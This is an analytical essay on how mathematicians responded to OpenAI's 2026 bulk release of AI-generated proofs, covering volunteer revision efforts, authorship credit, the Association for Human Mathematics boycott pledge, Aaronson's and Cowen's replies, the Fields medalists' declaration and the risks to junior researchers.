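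The argument works better as a reason to ask for payment or for terms of use. Terms may not be enough, however. Huiberts gives the example of speedrunners, players who try to finish video games as fast as possible. Her speedrunning community built a database of its records on speedrun.com, which agreed to distribute it under a Creative Commons license. According to Huiberts, the site now refuses to do so, and the communities around individual games are rushing to find somewhere else to host their leaderboards. The founders of oai-math-revised at least don't depend on OpenAI, because they control their own repository and anyone can copy it.

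### The case for revising

According to 36Kr's summary of the comments, supporters mainly argue that mathematicians need to understand the results, whoever produced them. Later work has to take a true theorem into account, and a company's careless release doesn't make the theorem less useful. Nellore and colleagues claim no more than this in their invitation, and they don't discuss payment or who is to blame for the poor write-ups.

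Crediting earlier work is another reason to revise the manuscripts. The references Tao added to manuscript 003 benefited earlier mathematicians, among others, by letting readers trace their ideas. These mathematicians have done nothing wrong, and a boycott of the manuscripts would leave them uncredited for longer. Silberman's principle helps them only if OpenAI acts on it.

A mathematician could repair a proof that matters to their own research and still object to how OpenAI published it and press the company to do better next time. That would fit the views of Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University whom 吕 cites. She hopes AI will help researchers explore problems that used to be too difficult, and she thinks companies should publish in a way that lets other mathematicians check the results, understand them and build on them.

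Supporters also argued that students can learn from the work. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how doctoral students have traditionally become experts by spending years on the details of technical arguments. They gain a sense of when an approach to a proof is promising and when it is leading them astray. A badly written proof could be good practice because the student has to fill the gaps, find out which steps are standard and work out the main idea.

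How much a student learns depends on who does this work. Cohn insists that people can't absorb deep understanding passively, whether from a book or a personal tutor, but have to reconstruct the ideas themselves. A student who asks a model for a new draft and corrects the grammar has skipped that reconstruction. The student may also miss the model's mistakes. In the University of Washington's account, researchers found that their AI could quickly write large amounts of complex code, then get stuck for hours on a task as trivial as printing the current loop iteration.

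Even careful work on a manuscript may be a poor use of a student's time, because a doctoral thesis normally needs new results and a model's proof may give few hints about why anyone would try its approach. A supervisor could partly make up for the lack of new results by choosing a manuscript whose methods the student needs anyway. A few weeks on such a proof would probably be well spent, but a student shouldn't spend a year working through a company's backlog of manuscripts.

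### When one company's model repairs another's text

Tao's use of Claude affects Silberman's argument in two ways. If a model can write the first draft of a revision, OpenAI would have to pay less for the work. But OpenAI's failure to do that work is also harder to excuse, since it could have had its own models redraft the manuscripts before release. Hiring an expert who can check the draft and knows which earlier papers it should cite would still be expensive.

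Using Claude for the revision makes the training-data objection slightly stronger, because it involves a second company. Everyone, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can read the finished revision, but Anthropic's systems also process the drafts and instructions. Whether a company may train on such sessions depends on its terms and the user's settings. Anyone who refuses to revise because the work might improve a commercial model therefore has the same reason not to use Claude.

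The use of Claude matters most for credit. Under arXiv's rule, the person who directed and checked the revision can be an author, but Claude can't. Yet Tao chose to list only OpenAI and an anonymous community as authors. This avoids the laundering that theHigherGeometer complained about, in which a respected mathematician's name makes a company's proof look more trustworthy. It also keeps OpenAI responsible as a listed author, as Silberman wants.

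But the same line leaves out the people who did the unpaid work, and if the revised text is good, readers may credit OpenAI for it. Going unnamed could hurt a postdoc looking for a job, though probably not Tao. Crediting OpenAI for the revision would also fit poorly with AGMAI's request, which 吕 reports, that labs not use mathematical results to market their models. A separate credit would solve most of this. The first page could list OpenAI's model as the source of the proof, name the person who revised and checked it, and disclose that Claude drafted the new version. Translators and editors already get credit this way without becoming authors.

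### OpenAI's response

Retraction Watch quoted OpenAI as describing the release as an effort to "enable further progress in mathematics", so by OpenAI's own standard the manuscripts need to be usable. The company has only partly addressed the complaints about exposition. It made early corrections, promised better writing in future, and produced the shorter version of its quasi-Riemann proof, which is the best evidence that it can do some of this work itself.

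OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences, which would help mathematicians study the results together, but that is different from paying someone to rewrite a particular proof. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not publicly offered to pay the volunteers of oai-math-revised or publicly replied to Silberman.

On 26 October, two days after the invitation on Tao's blog, OpenAI announced three more findings, in mathematics, computer science and physics. DoNews reports that this time the company called the manuscripts raw research material that still needed to be understood, and invited outside experts to organize teams to check and explain them. Three manuscripts are far easier to absorb than 722, and OpenAI was more honest about their condition. But it still relies on outside experts to explain them, so Silberman's question about who pays those experts applies here too.

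## The pledge to do mathematics without AI, and the replies to it

Some mathematicians would not do this work even for pay. More than a thousand members of the Association for Human Mathematics have promised not to give commercial AI companies any of their mathematical knowledge. The association condemned the October release a day after it appeared.

### What members promise

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding on 12 September, more than three weeks before the release. Mathematicians at all career stages run it collectively, and its main aim is to protect mathematics and its practitioners "from the jaws of AI companies". Joining is free, and members can volunteer for working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

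According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page, everyone who joins makes two public commitments. They will not provide commercial AI companies with technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and they will not publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including papers, referee reports, lecture notes and teaching materials.

A third commitment is optional. Members who make it join the "AI-free caucus" and find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting AI tools. Taken literally, the commitments have these effects:

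| Activity | Ordinary member | Member of the AI-free caucus |
|---|---|---|
| Advising an AI company | No | No |
| Publishing lecture notes that a model drafted | No | No |
| Finding a proof with ChatGPT, then writing the paper oneself | Yes | No |
| Writing a Lean proof by hand | Yes | Yes |

Becker and Yang could probably have been ordinary members and still worked as they did, since they rewrote ChatGPT's argument themselves. Their later use of ChatGPT for the final editing is more doubtful. Claude drafted Tao's revision of manuscript 003, and members have promised not to publish text of that kind.

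Money that reaches mathematicians indirectly is harder to classify. EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged $5 million to support mathematicians who review AI-generated research. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) says that what is probably the same money goes to a program of the Simons Foundation, which has no connection with Barry Simon. A member with such a grant would get the money from a foundation, but checking OpenAI's manuscripts might still count as technical labor for the company. OpenAI's $5 million is the closest it has come to what Silberman asked for, although neither outlet mentions the volunteers of oai-math-revised.

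### How many have signed

36Kr's figures for late October were right. On 21 October, Actu Alt Plus counted 1,008 members, 654 of them in the AI-free caucus. About two weeks earlier, the association's page had listed 808 members, with 532 in the caucus. The caucus's share stayed at about 65 percent, so the many people who joined after the October release were nearly as likely as the founders to join the caucus. The press had apparently not published a later count by early December. The association updates its public list about once a week, so the total has probably changed since.

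Other reports blurred the difference between the two groups. In *全球千名顶尖数学家联手抵制人工智能* (2026), a Chinese technology news item of 23 October, 快科技 reported that all of the more than one thousand members had sworn off AI in their research. That overstates the number by more than half, since 354 had made no such promise.

Barely one thousand people joined, including graduate students, in a profession with tens of thousands of researchers, so it is even less accurate to say that thousands of mathematicians have declared war on AI. Members also promise to restrict only their own conduct, not to stop others from using AI. As Actu Alt Plus points out, joining is a public signature and doesn't create a rule for any journal or university.

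The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many mathematicians agree with the association. Membership is public, and a doctoral student who joins may lose a future employer, while a professor with a permanent post may lose only some consulting fees. Some people who share the association's worries will have stayed off the list for that reason, and others may have joined mainly to protest against OpenAI.

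### The statement of 7 October

The pledge covers all commercial AI companies, but the Association for Human Mathematics directed its statement about the October release at OpenAI alone. The full text is on its *Statements* (2026) page. The association first cites lawsuits accusing OpenAI of plagiarism and copyright infringement, which have no bearing on whether the proofs are correct. It then accuses OpenAI of disregarding the norms that keep mathematics trustworthy, calls the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power", and ends by urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a vision of science centered on human understanding.

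A mathematician could follow that call by switching from ChatGPT to Claude, but could not advise Anthropic and remain a member, because the first commitment also covers Anthropic.

The association also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics. It was too early to know. Thorner and others soon built on some of the manuscripts, so those did advance the subject, even if OpenAI left most of the explaining to others.

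Tao's blog carried the Association for Human Mathematics statement as a guest post. The association's communications working group signed it, and Tao's name does not appear in the statement. His short note above it gives no opinion of it. Two weeks later, he put nearly the same note above a guest post by Tristan Buckmaster.

The repost alone is therefore no evidence that Tao endorsed the boycott. He evidently thought his readers should see the statement, but he could have agreed with it, disagreed or been undecided. He can endorse things much more plainly, as he did in September when he wrote that he was "proud" to have signed a different declaration.

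Some reporters did not distinguish the association's statement from the September declaration. On 12 October the Chinese news outlet 上观新闻 reported, in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩牵头全球数学家，全面抵制OpenAI* (2026), that Tao had led the association in issuing a joint statement and a full boycott of OpenAI. The article also gives Tao's view of how a solved conjecture leads to seminars, lectures and finally textbooks. The association's statement contains nothing like this, but a passage in the September declaration closely matches it, so the reporter had probably merged the two.

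### The argument for refusal

The Association for Human Mathematics explains on its home page why it refuses to work with AI companies. Its reasons amount to an argument with three premises, each supporting a different part of the pledge.

**Mathematics aims at human understanding.** The association holds that progress requires expertise, which people develop through writing and careful thinking. If machines both produce and read the mathematics, nobody develops that expertise. This premise is the least controversial. Tao, Calegari, Cohn and Aaronson all put understanding at or near the center of mathematics.

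People notice gaps in their own understanding when they have to write an argument out, which is a fairly good reason for the ban on publishing AI-generated text. Members quoted by 快科技 also say that they don't want to switch off the part of the brain that thinks, and that they would not publish a result they couldn't fully understand and confirm themselves.

It gives weaker support to avoiding AI in research altogether. Bryce Kerr gets the main ideas of a proof from a model but fills in the details himself, which is close to the careful thinking the association wants to protect. A student who accepts the model's first answer learns much less. How someone uses the tool therefore matters a great deal, but the third commitment does not distinguish between these two uses.

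**The companies' incentives conflict with that aim.** The association says the AI industry chose mathematics to advertise its products, regardless of the consequences for the discipline. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) makes the same charge in more detail about an event at Caltech, planned to begin on 30 October, in which participants would try to solve open research problems by prompting language models. Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits. Leech and colleagues estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000 for an average October result, and at that rate the credits would pay for 2,000 to 20,000 attempts.

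The letter objects that the companies would get the publicity within days, and mathematicians would then spend weeks or months checking the results without pay or credit. The October release is good evidence for this, because an announcement of 372 results attracts attention whether or not anyone can read the proofs. But a company that wants scientists as customers also gains from a reputation for work they can use, and OpenAI promised better exposition after the complaints.

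**Helping the companies makes them stronger.** The association writes that it strives "not to be complicit" in the AI industry's effects on society, the environment and the economy, though it doesn't state this premise explicitly. The premise is most convincing for expert labor. Few people can judge whether a model's proof in an obscure field is right, so a specialist who refuses to do it may be hard to replace. A well-known mathematician's praise is also valuable to a company trying to sell its model.

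An ordinary subscription matters far less, because one customer's fee makes no difference to a company that size. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer pays the developer nothing. Perhaps for this reason, the association makes it compulsory to refuse to work for the companies but optional to refuse to use their products.

### Aaronson's reply

Aaronson responded on 9 October, in an update to his post on the release. He began with the association's statement that mathematicians had not asked for the work, a sentence that many people had mocked on social media. He asked readers to imagine G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who recognized Srinivasa Ramanujan's talent, demanding to know who had asked Ramanujan for all those new identities. The comparison is even better than Aaronson makes it, because Ramanujan left thousands of results without proofs, and later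 mathematicians spent decades supplying them.

His main objection is to the idea that nobody should use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems. He gives three reasons.

Aaronson argues that anyone may solve an open problem, including a corporation that people hate. The association could accept this and still object to how OpenAI published the solutions, and its statement does criticize the "publication model". But the association also objects to the work having been done at all, and Aaronson's argument answers that objection well. Barry Simon did not reserve Problem 8 for particular people when he published his list, and Becker and Yang needed no one's permission to work on it with ChatGPT.

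He adds that a ban couldn't be enforced, because anyone with a subscription will soon have the same capabilities. This happened less than seven weeks later, when Khanna, Putterman and Song posted their minimum spanning tree algorithm, whose main ideas came from 6.2 Astra. A rule that bound only the laboratories' internal teams would not have prevented that paper. But his objection has little force against the pledge, which binds only its members. It applies more to AGMAI's request, which the association supported, that companies stop testing advanced problems on internal models.

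Aaronson's third reason is that the association's argument for leaving the problems alone rests on mathematicians' careers and not on the public interest. He did care about those careers, one of which was his wife's. But his criticism is a little unfair, because the association does appeal to the public interest when it warns that students are losing the chance to understand mathematics deeply and that journals face an explosion of submissions with AI coauthors. Society needs people who understand mathematics and journals that can check what they publish.

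Aaronson partly agrees. In the same update, he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October results could do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. He calls this another reason to keep human understanding at the center. It remains disputed whether leaving a problem unsolved helps understanding.

The case for leaving Simon's L² conjecture to human mathematicians was probably weak. So few of them were working on it that a solution could have taken decades, and hardly any careers depended on the outcome. The case is stronger in a field where many students are close to an answer, because they would probably find it themselves within a few years and learn a lot on the way. A general rule against solving open problems with AI would apply equally to both cases.

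The association's home page does not mention Aaronson. Its comments about students and journals begin to answer his third point, but nothing on the page answers his second.

### The Fields medalists' declaration

The declaration that Tao was proud to sign appeared three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result and the day before the association announced its founding. The declaration's 25 initial signatories have all won the Fields Medal. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that it grew out of a week of discussions among them. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, described the declaration as reflecting many mathematicians' growing alarm.

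The medalists' central complaint is that AI companies use open problems as benchmarks to measure and compare their models. Mathematicians have also used famous problems as a measure, but they took a solution as a sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other people then discussed and simplified the idea, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that only wants to show that its model can solve the problem has reached its goal before that work begins. The medalists warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

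They share the association's first two premises but don't ask anyone to boycott a company or give up AI. They write that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical understanding, and that the profession will have to adapt. Tao's later use of Claude is consistent with this.

| | Association for Human Mathematics | Fields medalists' declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Main objection | AI companies threaten mathematics and society | Companies use open problems as benchmarks |
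| Using AI in research | Optional promise to abstain | No objection in principle |
| Working with AI companies | Members must refuse | No position |
| What it asks of others | Stop working with OpenAI | Address the problem urgently |

The declaration's weakness is that it names no measure a company could adopt or refuse, though this probably helped the medalists agree within a week. The signatories differ about what should follow. Martin Hairer joined AGMAI, which advises laboratories on releasing results. Efim Zelmanov, in an interview in 虎嗅网's *25名顶尖数学家炮轰AI巨头“抢成果”* (2026), called OpenAI's conduct academic plunder and a way to generate excitement before it sells shares to the public. Artur Avila, who solved three of Barry Simon's problems, also signed.

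Tao regretted that the medalists hadn't had time to consult more widely. He contrasted their declaration with the earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a community initiative endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. So support for some change in how AI is introduced into mathematics extends well beyond the association's members.

The economist Tyler Cowen sympathizes with part of the declaration. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry their field's basic ways of thinking in their heads once a machine can supply the answer. He admits that his own status depends on those ways of thinking. But he expects enormous benefits for economics, most of which today's economists can't foresee. He also objects that the medalists give no argument for their claim that the people who control AI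 will largely determine whether it helps or harms mathematics.

Cowen has a point about the long run, especially if Aaronson is right that these capabilities will soon be available to everyone. But in the autumn of 2026, a few people's decisions mattered a good deal. OpenAI chose to publish its manuscripts all at once and as they were, and much of the anger that followed was about those choices.

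### Junior researchers and the sharing of problems

Zelmanov worried most about young mathematicians. They have usually got their first jobs by solving problems of medium difficulty and publishing the solutions. If a company can solve such problems at the push of a button, he said, then in the long run all young mathematicians will lose their jobs.

That prediction is extreme, but the October release had already caused some of the damage he feared. In a 15 October interview reported by EconoTimes, Tao said the release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects and that mathematicians working on overlapping problems had received no advance notice. By then he had looked at about ten of the papers, and found a few of the ideas inventive but much of the collection hard to understand.

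Tao described moderately hard problems as a way for students and postdocs to develop expertise and demonstrate it. After a solution is published, a student can still learn by working on the problem without looking at the answer. Tao wants education to keep such practice, just as children learn arithmetic by hand before they use calculators. The student can no longer publish the result as new, however, so a hiring committee has less evidence of the student's expertise.

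OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it tried. If a thesis depends on three problems of that kind, OpenAI tries all of them, and the outcomes are independent, the student has roughly a 25 percent chance of losing at least one. Stronger models would raise that chance.

Tao feared that mathematicians would respond by keeping their questions to themselves. This would be sensible for each of them, because others are unlikely to solve a question first if they don't know about it. But if everyone did it, students would find fewer good problems, and two people who each had half a solution might never meet. Becker and Yang found their problem on a list that had been public for 26 years. Barry Simon had little to lose by publishing the list in 2000, since most likely another mathematician would solve one of the problems and explain how.

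Buckmaster was more concerned that companies might obtain unpublished ideas. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), he accuses AI companies of strip-mining data that include unpublished work, private notes and grant applications, which outsiders can't easily check. He also sees a clear conflict of interest even without that accusation, because the companies compete against their own customers using internal models that those customers can't use. For its Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI reportedly ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which would have taken a single agent about a hundred years.

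Like Tao, Buckmaster doesn't want mathematicians to give up AI. He hopes language models will help them make more of physics rigorous, including derivations they couldn't do by hand. He also expects the gap in resources to shrink, as it did in chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer the public could not use, but a phone now plays far better. Cheaper computing would let a student compete with a laboratory, but it would also let thousands of other people work on the same problem.

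Advance notice would help with the complaint Tao raised, but a company can only warn people if it knows what they are working on. Established mathematicians have papers and talks that show this, but a second-year doctoral student usually has no such record and would have to describe an unfinished project to a company that might finish it first. A confidential register might avoid this problem if it were run independently of the AI companies and students trusted it with their best ideas.
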